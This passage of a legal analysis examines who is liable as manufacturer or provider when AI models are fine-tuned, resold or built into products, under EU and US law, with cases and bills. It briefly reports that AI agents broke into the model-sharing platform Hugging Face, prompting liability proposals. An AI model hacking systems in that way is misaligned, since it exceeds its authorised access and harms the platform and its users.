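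Control also matters if E replaces its model without telling F. F agreed to build the assistant on E's service, and most API terms let the supplier update the service, so the new model is probably within F's control, in which case F can't argue that the defect appeared only after it sold the assistant. If the contract fixed the model version, F could argue that it never consented to the replacement, but a court might answer that F chose to make its product depend on E.

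### Whether a small fine-tune can create a manufacturer

C's fine-tuning was far below the AI Act's one-third threshold, so C is probably not a provider. Lawyers disagree about whether a company in C's position can still be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

Article 4(18) uses the definition of substantial modification in product safety law if that law sets a threshold. Otherwise, the Directive applies its own test, which closely follows the first two criteria in the Blue Guide. Under this test, a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and creates a different hazard or a higher risk. Recital 39 gives a looser version, under which a change in intended functions, compliance or risk profile is enough by itself. The article takes precedence over the recital, so both parts of the stricter test must be met.

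Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act to set the threshold for substantial modification. Recital 39 of the Directive mentions the General Product Safety Regulation, which has a risk-based test for consumer products, but they argue that the AI Act is the more specific law and that its definition in Article 3(23) should take precedence. A new provider under the AI Act would then also be a new manufacturer under the Directive, as long as the Directive's other conditions were met. Companies would have to assess a modification only once, and the answer wouldn't depend on whether the AI was inside a consumer product.

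This works well for high-risk AI systems but not for models. Article 3(23) measures a change against the high-risk requirements and the assessed purpose, neither of which applies to a general-purpose model. The one-third threshold comes only from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. These probably do not count as "rules on product safety", especially since they mainly determine who has to write documentation and follow copyright law.

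If product safety law has no threshold for modified models, the Directive's own test applies to C. Clinical training changes the model's purpose and performance, and it creates a risk of harmful medical answers. C could reply that A foresaw such changes when it invited people to fine-tune its model, but inviting changes is not the same as assessing their risks. C would therefore probably be a manufacturer without being a provider.

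| Source of the threshold | C fine-tunes A's model | G retrains F's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, with the Commission's one-third threshold for models | Almost certainly not substantial | Substantial if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
| AI Act, with Hacker and Holweg's risk-based test for models | Probably substantial | Same as above |
| Medical device law | Doesn't apply if the model has no medical purpose | Substantial if the change may affect compliance |
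| The Directive's own test | Probably substantial | Applies only if no safety law sets a threshold |

C would probably be both a provider and a manufacturer under Hacker and Holweg's position, because their own test for providers counts risk as well as compute. If a court instead accepted their link between the two roles but kept the Commission's threshold, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would become a manufacturer by modifying it, however dangerous the result.

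For models, it seems better to let the roles differ. A high threshold spares small developers paperwork, but that is a poor reason to excuse them from liability when their changes injure someone. Separate tests give companies somewhat less certainty, and a small developer may not realise that it needs insurance. But if the same high threshold applied to liability, an injured person could not sue the company that introduced the defect, and could sue F only if F had not gone bankrupt.

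German law may favour the separate approach. According to Ampovska, the government's draft of December 2025 put the Directive's own test into the German statute. The European Justice Forum, an industry group, objected that the test was too easy to meet and wanted it to require a significant change in hazard or risk. But member states can't depart from the Directive, so German courts could not ignore a threshold that EU safety law sets.

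C may be liable even if its fine-tuning was not substantial. Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops a product, and C published its own version of the model under its own name. C could object that the legislators meant to exempt people who make only insubstantial changes from liability, but the recital it would cite concerns repairs and similar operations.

If C counts as an ordinary manufacturer, it cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not affect. Only a modifier under Article 8(2) has that defence. On a literal reading, a company that made a minor change and renamed the model would be worse off than one that made a substantial change and kept the name. A court could avoid this by letting C use the defence even if it counts as an ordinary manufacturer.

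### Hospitals that retrain or build their own software

Ampovska describes a hospital that buys an AI system for finding lung nodules on CT scans. The manufacturer designed it for the general population, but the hospital treats mostly elderly, high-risk patients, so it retrains the system on 5,000 of its own scans. Six months later, the system misses a nodule in a 72-year-old patient, whose cancer then progresses.

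She concludes that the hospital in her example has become the manufacturer, because its retraining introduced a bias that raised the risk, and the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee that retraining. The hospital can't use the defence for unaffected parts because its own modification caused the defect.

Ampovska takes the threshold from the General Product Safety Regulation and medical device law, not from the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg's argument is hard to apply to hospitals until the AI Act's high-risk rules reach medical devices, which is due in August 2028 but may never happen. The General Product Safety Regulation fits poorly too, since a hospital scanning system isn't a consumer product. That leaves device law, under which the test is only whether a change may affect compliance. But device law doesn't use the term "substantial modification", so a court could decide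 that it sets no threshold and apply the Directive's own test. The hospital in Ampovska's example would probably meet either test.

In Ampovska's view, a hospital that uses a system for an unapproved purpose without changing the software does not become a manufacturer. If G used F's assistant for adults on children, G could face a negligence claim and might even take on a manufacturer's duties under device law, but it would not have modified the product. Ampovska's view fits the Directive's wording, which requires a modification of the product itself.

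G would also be a manufacturer if it built its own triage tool, because Article 4(10) covers products that someone develops for their own use. The European Law Institute relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which one hospital had made a defective fluid for use in another hospital run by the same authority. The Court held that the product liability rules applied even though nobody had sold the fluid. It is uncertain whether the Court would extend this to software closely tied to a medical service. If it did, G could be liable for its tool even if device law exempted the tool as an in-house device. Public funding would not protect G, since the recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial.

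### Defences and joint liability

A defendant that relies on a defence must prove it. To avoid liability, A can show that the defect probably did not exist when A released the model. This defence should succeed if C's training caused the error and A had no control over C's work. Neither F nor E can use it for software, updates or missing safety updates within its control.

The maker of a component can argue that the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. In the earlier example, E's new model missed 13% of urgent patients at F's old cut-off but only 7% at a lower one. If F had kept the old cut-off despite that result, E could argue that the assistant was defective because of F's design rather than E's model.

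The defence for unaffected parts suits a machine whose new motor works but whose old brakes fail. It is much harder to use for a fine-tuned model, which often has no separate modified part. The best evidence is probably a comparison of the two versions. Suppose A's model underrates the patient's symptoms in 100 of 1,000 tests and C's version in 102. C could then argue that the defect was already there. If the counts are 10 and 120 instead, the defence will fail.

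Hacker and Holweg use the same reasoning to divide liability between the original developer and the modifier. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier alone is liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable, and the modifier is too if the modification made the problem worse. This rule is sensible between A and C, but F is liable for the finished product either way.

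A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, though member states may restrict this defence. Ampovska cites a concern that the defence gives manufacturers a reason to claim that a defect was there from the start but was impossible to find. The test is whether the most advanced knowledge available would have revealed the defect, even if C didn't have that knowledge. C would have difficulty with this defence because researchers have already published evidence that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

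If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If she is entitled to €600,000 and sues only F, F must pay all of it. F can then try to recover a share from E and C under national law, unless it has validly waived that right. The companies, rather than the patient, therefore have to work out who did what to the model.

### The ten-year period

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Claimants must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.

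A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not. If A releases its model commercially in March 2027 and C publishes a substantially modified version in June 2030, claims over A's original expire in March 2037 and claims over C's version in June 2040. Someone injured in 2038 could still sue C but probably not A.

For downloads, the date again depends on whether each copy counts as a separate product. If it does, a copy of A's model that someone downloads in 2036 could lead to claims until 2046. That seems a long time for a lab to be liable for a file it published once, although A could limit its exposure by taking the file down.

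Izquierdo Grau thinks that a period starting at the first release is unsuitable for products that keep learning, because their features may change over time. The recitals partly address this by treating a product as newly supplied when continuous learning substantially modifies it. But a system that learns a little every day may have no identifiable date on which it was substantially modified.

### The dispute over new AI liability rules

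In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in claims under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially hasty and ill-conceived, because claims for discrimination or damage to reputation still depend on national rules that claimants can find very hard to satisfy.

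The dispute returned in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In an October debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

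The division only partly follows party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

Kokalari's answer doesn't cover compensation, because the AI Act has no liability rules. National courts may still use a breach of the Act as evidence of fault. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident, because only people can claim under it and Hugging Face is a company. A person injured during a lab's internal test might also have no claim if the lab hadn't placed the model on the market or put it into service.

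Reviving the withdrawn proposal would help people whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, but it would not settle whether C is a manufacturer, because the proposal dealt with evidence and proof of fault, not the threshold for substantial modification. The Commission's overdue guidelines on that threshold and, eventually, a ruling from the Court of Justice matter more for C.

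## How US courts and statutes treat suppliers and modifiers of AI models

No US federal statute settles which company in a supply chain counts as the manufacturer of an AI model, except in regulated fields such as medical devices. Product liability is mostly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions. Many state courts draw on the Restatements, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it.

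If the patient with sepsis had gone to a US hospital that uses Firm F's triage assistant, she could sue F, which designed and sold it. Her lawyers would also consider suing Reseller E, Company C and Lab A, particularly if F had little money.

### Whether software is a product

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. If the assistant is a service, the patient has to prove negligence. For most of the twentieth century, courts hardly needed to define "product" because products were physical objects. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, explains in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that the 1990s Restatement on product liability deliberately left the question of whether software is a product to later cases.

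Geistfeld also theorizes that tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a physical object, so a court can judge the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. By that reasoning, a downloaded file of weights looks more like a product than a hosted model does, because the host can change its model at any time.

The later cases conflict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited two California decisions. A state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court allowed product claims over the functions of social media platforms. A Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted a driver who then hit him, so his complaint did not concern any ideas the app conveyed.

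Many courts therefore separate a program's design from the information it delivers. This distinction is hard to apply to language models because, as Geistfeld points out, information is all they produce. The patient could complain about a wrong statement (her priority score) or about a badly designed program that produces wrong scores. She would choose the second description, and a court that accepted it would have to decide which companies in the chain are liable.

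### Sellers, component makers and own brands

Under the traditional rule in section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, anyone in the business of selling a product is strictly liable if it is defective and injures someone. The rule covers wholesalers and shops as well as manufacturers, even if they could not have found the defect. By contrast, a distributor in the EU can usually avoid liability by naming a manufacturer or importer in the EU.

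Many states have since passed "innocent seller" laws, which protect businesses that only pass products on. In Texas, a seller that didn't make the product is generally not liable. It loses that protection if it helped design the product, if it altered the product in a way that caused the harm, or if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. California has no such general protection.

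A supplier can count as a distributor without charging money. The newer Restatement includes companies that provide products free to promote either the product or some other commercial activity. Lab A could be covered if it gives away its model to attract customers to its paid services. Developer D, who uploads merged models as a hobby, probably isn't covered.

A company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. It is not liable merely for selling a part that someone else uses badly. The comments to the newer Restatement add that a basic raw material such as sand can't be defectively designed, so whoever chose the material is responsible for using it in the wrong place.

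Under the apparent manufacturer rule, a company that sells another's product as its own is liable as if it had made it. The rule adds little where every seller is strictly liable anyway, but it matters in states such as Texas, where the protection for innocent sellers doesn't extend to manufacturers.

A manufacturer can argue that someone else altered the product. Section 402A requires the product to reach the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the machine's design. In many other states, the defence fails if the maker could have foreseen the alteration.

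New York has also limited the defence, which doesn't protect a manufacturer that purposely designed the product to work without its safety device. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

### Google's alleged part in Character.AI

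*Garcia* is the most useful US ruling so far on the liability of a company that supports another company's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters in Character Technologies' app, Character A.I. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

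The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as characters designed to imitate human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the app's ideas or expressions. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, but the court was not prepared to hold that the model's output was speech.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier language model that Google declined to release publicly on safety grounds. Garcia alleged that they began work on their startup while still at Google, and that Google engineers had invented and first built the model underlying the app.

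The court said Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the startup used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. It compared this to a case in which brand-name drug companies did not become component suppliers when generic drug makers copied their labels. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and the court found this enough to support the claim that Google had supplied a component.

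She also had to allege that Google took a substantial part in the integration. The court relied on Google's cloud services for this. According to the complaint, the startup could not have built or maintained its product without Google's specialised chips. The court called this a "considerable level of involvement" and contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker had not been enough by itself.

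Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted the startup also survived. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models, and the court noted that Google had allegedly adapted its services to the startup's needs. In an earlier Supreme Court case, Twitter avoided liability for terrorists' use of its platform partly because it offered them the same service as everyone else. A company that sells standard API access to any customer is therefore better placed to defend against such a claim than one that helps a customer fit the model to the customer's own product.

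No appeals court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The settlements covered cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms, according to Dawn. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

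In October 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) listed Character.AI's bankruptcy filing among the week's news. Anyone with a later claim against the company would have good reason to look for a solvent supplier to sue.

### The ChatGPT cases

*Raine v. OpenAI* is better known but less relevant to supply chains, because OpenAI both made the model and sold the service. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including theirs, be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California titled them *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title doesn't mean that the court has accepted ChatGPT as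 a product.

By July there were about two dozen claims, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). The litigation was still at an early stage and could last for years. Because Microsoft is also a defendant, the litigation may eventually produce a ruling on the liability of a company that didn't develop ChatGPT.

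In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits, too, are against the original developer.

None of these cases involves an independent company that published weights, fine-tuned someone else's model or resold an API. No prominent US ruling appears to have decided whether such a company is liable for injuries the model causes, so A, C and E have to rely on doctrines courts developed for machines, drugs and car parts.

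### Lab A, Company C and Reseller E

If A's original model already underrated the symptoms of sepsis, the patient could argue that A supplied a defective component. *Garcia* gives A only limited help, because its passage on public technology seems to concern know-how that anyone could use, whereas A gave C a finished model.

A's better argument is that a general-purpose model resembles a raw material, because A made it for many uses and had no say in the decision to use it for emergency triage. The comparison has limits, because a raw material such as sand isn't designed, while A chose the model's training data and safeguards. The argument is most convincing when the complaint is that the model was a poor choice for triage, and least convincing when the model has a fault that would be dangerous in almost any use.

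If C's training introduced the error, A can rely on the alteration defence. That defence is harder to make in states where the only test is whether the alteration was foreseeable, because A published the weights so that people could retrain them. The patient might also argue that A designed its safeguards to be removable, like a machine guard made to lift off. That seems unfair to A if it did its best to make them hard to remove. A may still have a duty to warn that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards, which it could easily do with a clear warning on the download page.

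C is the maker of the retrained component and can't blame the alteration on anyone else. If its clinical text caused the low score, C would be liable, provided the court treats the model as a product and C distributed it commercially. C's strongest defence may be that it is in the EU, because a US court needs some connection between C and the state before it can hear the case. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a claim against a British manufacturer, even though its machine had injured a worker there. A company that only posts a file for anyone to download could make a similar argument.

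That would leave E more exposed. E sells C's model under its own brand, which makes both the seller rule and the apparent manufacturer rule relevant. In a state with an innocent seller law, E could lose its protection either because it presents itself as the manufacturer or because C is out of reach. E's remaining argument is that API access is a service. This argument is stronger in the US than in the EU, where the Product Liability Directive expressly covers software supplied through the cloud.

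Naming C could also help E more in the US than in Europe. Under the comments to the older Restatement, a company isn't an apparent manufacturer if the label clearly identifies the actual manufacturer and states that the company only distributes the product. The newer Restatement is stricter when the product was made specially for the seller, but C publishes its model for everyone. E would have to put the notice where customers see it, because a line deep in the documentation is unlikely to outweigh E's brand on every page.

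The US rule on licensed brands is also narrower than the EU rule that made Philips liable. Under the newer Restatement, the owner of a licensed trademark is liable only if it takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product. A lab that requires modified versions to carry its model's name would therefore face less risk of liability in the US.

### What the Amazon cases mean for Platform B

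The nearest precedents for a host like B concern goods that other companies sold through Amazon's marketplace, and they disagree.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer. The seller used a false name and never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon box. A California appeal court held that Amazon was strictly liable if the battery was defective, because it was an essential link between the seller and the buyer. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, another California appeal court allowed a claim over a hoverboard that the seller, not Amazon, had shipped.

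In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the product, but the Texas Supreme Court held that it wasn't a seller because it had never held title. Ohio's supreme court had reached a similar result the year before, over caffeine powder that killed a teenager. In Pennsylvania, a federal appeal panel ruled against Amazon in 2019 over a dog collar, but the full court set that ruling aside, and the case ended before the state's supreme court could answer the question.

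B has a good defence under either approach if it only hosts free downloads. It stores and delivers the file, as Amazon did with the battery, but it takes no payment and doesn't stand between A and a paying customer. If B also runs A's model on its own servers and charges for each request, a California court could well treat it as part of the chain of distribution.

The Texas test is harder to apply to models, because software suppliers normally grant a licence and keep title. On a strict reading, nobody in the chain could be a seller, which can't be right for A. A court would probably look for whoever granted the licence, and that still favours B.

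B could also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The court in *Bolger* held that section 230 didn't protect Amazon, because the claim depended on Amazon's role in selling the battery and not on anything it had published. The defence is more plausible for B, because the model file it hosts and delivers, unlike a battery, may itself be information.

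### Compute and risk tests in the states

Legislators have tried several ways to separate those who build models from those who change them.

| Law or bill | Test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
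| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with a size test for developers | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | A deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026; legislators then took up a narrower replacement |
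| Federal AI LEAD Act | A deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function or design | Not passed |

SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, equal to 30% of its threshold for original training. This is close to the European Commission's one-third line, but the Commission measures against the compute used to train the particular model. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with less compute than SB 1047's threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified version didn't cause a catastrophe. The Commission's guidelines may leave such smaller changes without a provider.

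Developers of open models disliked that part of the bill because they can't supervise strangers who retrain their weights. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure but dropped the separate threshold for fine-tuning. It counts the compute for the original training together with later fine-tuning, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a huge model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer. A's training used about 1/140 of the threshold compute, and C's fine-tuning also falls far short.

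The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had an unusual rule covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training cost more than $5 million. This would have covered some models that a test based only on training compute misses. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, including by adopting its $500 million revenue test.

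SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large labs to disclose their safety practices. They don't determine who compensates the patient, but they could influence it. Geistfeld thinks courts could draw on the published practices when deciding what reasonable care requires, which would reward labs for improving them.

AB 316 applies directly to lawsuits and has no size threshold. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. C couldn't argue that its model acted on its own, but it could argue that the error came from A's training.

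Colorado's 2024 definition is the closest US equivalent to Hacker and Holweg's risk-based test, because it depends on what a change does and not on how much compute it takes. It treats anyone whose change creates a risk of discrimination as a developer, but it counts no other risk. If C's fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising sepsis in everyone equally, the definition wouldn't cover it. Legislators have been rewriting the law, so a company relying on this definition would need to check the current text.

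### The AI LEAD Act's rule on modifiers

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would settle several of these questions nationwide. It would classify AI systems as products and make their developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects.

A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system for themselves or others, would be liable as a developer if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A change that only reduces a risk would not count as a substantial modification. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm that a substantial modification alone caused.

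Under the definition, a change is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A's licence authorises fine-tuning, so, oddly, C's clinical training might not be a substantial modification even if it made the model dangerous. A would then lose its protection. This could push open-weight labs like A towards narrower licences that list the uses and changes they don't authorise.

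C would probably still be liable as a developer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, and it counts fine-tuning and choosing training data as part of design. C did both for its own version. The rule on deployers would then matter mostly for companies that adapt a system without producing their own version.

E would normally have a good defence under the bill, because a deployer that licenses a system isn't liable merely for owning or using it. A court would have to dismiss E from the case if the developer was a party, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, and E had neither modified nor misused the system. But if C was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court could hold E liable to the same extent as C. This rule resembles an innocent seller law and would give E a strong reason to check whether C is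 insured before building a business on its model. The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the US, much as the EU requires an authorised representative.

The AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and passage looks very unlikely.

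### Proposals after the summer's AI incidents

Interest in liability has also grown in the US since the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley called for new AI rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill under which both developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

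Another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it passed, the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act might no longer matter. Its effect on ordinary state product liability, which is what would matter to an injured patient, would depend on the exact wording.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the value chain, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any liable company. The bill would settle who counts as the manufacturer for the largest labs, but it probably wouldn't cover A's small model or C's version of it.

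Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The worry is reasonable, but dividing liability much as Hacker and Holweg propose would largely address it. A would be liable only for defects in the version it released, and C for defects it added.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute is working on a set of principles, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that would take roughly this approach. The project covers physical injury and property damage and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects. Geistfeld leads it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. There are too few cases to restate, so they apply existing tort doctrine to AI. Geistfeld lists open-source foundation models and the layered supply chain among the hard questions.

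In the interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, Geistfeld describes AI as a stack of layers, with the base model at the bottom and safeguards and applications above it. He says the usual picture of a component maker supplying an assembler doesn't fit. Each company's duties depend on what it can control from its layer. Only the base model's developer can choose that model's training data, so the developer has the main responsibility for it. A company that fine-tunes the model has its own duties for the data it adds. The companies that run the finished system are responsible for monitoring.

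The draft principle on reasonable care covers anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" an AI model or system. That wording seems broad enough to include A, C and E, even where strict liability doesn't apply. A would have to take care with the original training and the release, and C with its clinical text. E sees the traffic through its API, so it would be better placed than A or C to notice a problem, though only F and the hospital can compare the scores with patients' outcomes.

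This approach avoids having to pick one manufacturer, and it handles small fine-tunes better than a compute threshold does. But companies can't be sure in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. With a compute threshold, even a badly chosen one, a hospital supplier could more easily tell whether it must test its fine-tuned model.

The project is also slow, and Geistfeld expects it to take at least a decade. The advisers were lukewarm about the first attempt to separate products from services, and the reporters rewrote it. The American Law Institute's page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists a meeting on the draft for 26 June 2026. The institute's council and then its members must approve the text. But courts sometimes cite preliminary drafts, so the principles could affect a case about a modified model well before the institute adopts them.

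## Proving who changed a model and sharing the duties by contract

A court that divides responsibility by what each company controlled must first find out what each company did. For Company C, most of the legal tests depend on the same few facts: which model it started from, what training it added, how the model behaved before and after that training, and when C released the result. C can easily record these facts when it publishes its model, but they may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

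| Record | C's entry | What it helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent model and version | Lab A's 8-billion-parameter model, with the file's hash | Who made the original, and whether it already had the fault |
| New data | 150 million tokens of clinical text, with their sources | Whether the change added a risk, and what C must document if it is a provider |
| Compute | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the method of calculation | Whether C crossed the one-third line |
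| Tests before and after | The same questions, put to both models | Whether the change affected safety or compliance |
| Release dates | The day each version became available in the EU | Which rules apply and when claims expire |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different code, so a hash identifies a version more reliably than a name does.

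Under Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, which can include these records. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and consider trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so thousands of pages of raw training logs might not be enough.

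The duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that kept no records therefore hasn't necessarily refused to disclose them, but it will have little evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. The article also applies only between claimant and defendant. If the patient with sepsis sues only Firm F, she can't use the article to get C's training records, and F may not be able to get them either unless a contract or national procedural law gives it that right.

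### Testing the original and the modified model side by side

Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. The original developer would test its model with standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. The method also works when several companies modify a model in turn, because each can run the same tests on its own version.

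Suppose an expert in the patient's case collects the records of 500 other people who had sepsis. The expert runs these records through each stage of the chain with the same instructions and counts how often the priority score is too low. The figures are invented.

| Version tested | Scores too low, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| A's original model | 11 (2.2%) |
| C's fine-tuned model | 64 (12.8%) |
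| C's model through Reseller E's API | 66 (13.2%) |
| F's complete assistant | 63 (12.6%) |

The error rate jumps at C and then barely changes. Chance would produce a gap as large as that between A and C far less than once in a million comparisons, but the small differences after C could easily be due to chance. The expert then runs the patient's record 200 times on each model, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A's model gives her a low priority 3 times and C's model 128 times. This is strong evidence that C's training caused her low score.

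A's model still made 11 mistakes. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, A is liable too if that number is statistically significant, but they don't specify what to compare it with. Every language model makes some errors, so if similar models also miss about 2% of these patients, A can argue that its model was as safe as the public could expect.

For Developer D's merged model, the expert would have to test both parents. A fault that appears in neither would be evidence that the merge caused it.

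All of this requires access to the exact versions that were in use, but vendors often retire old models. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified reference copies. They consider this feasible because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes, although the training data would be too large and sensitive to include. They also suggest a voluntary register of the main features of modified models.

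They would also let courts presume that the original model was at fault if its developer had deposited no copy. The developer could rebut this with documents or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation, and it would put pressure on developers to use a repository that is described as voluntary. It makes most sense for closed models, because A's model is already public and anyone who keeps a copy with a matching hash can test it.

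### How much of a model's history is public

The largest studies of model histories use data from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a parent, and 7.1% named their training data. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) had also found that fewer than 30% named a parent.

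An authority can't tell from an empty field whether someone trained the model from scratch or left out its origin. Because some models have no parent, the 70% figure isn't the share of uploaders who conceal where their models came from.

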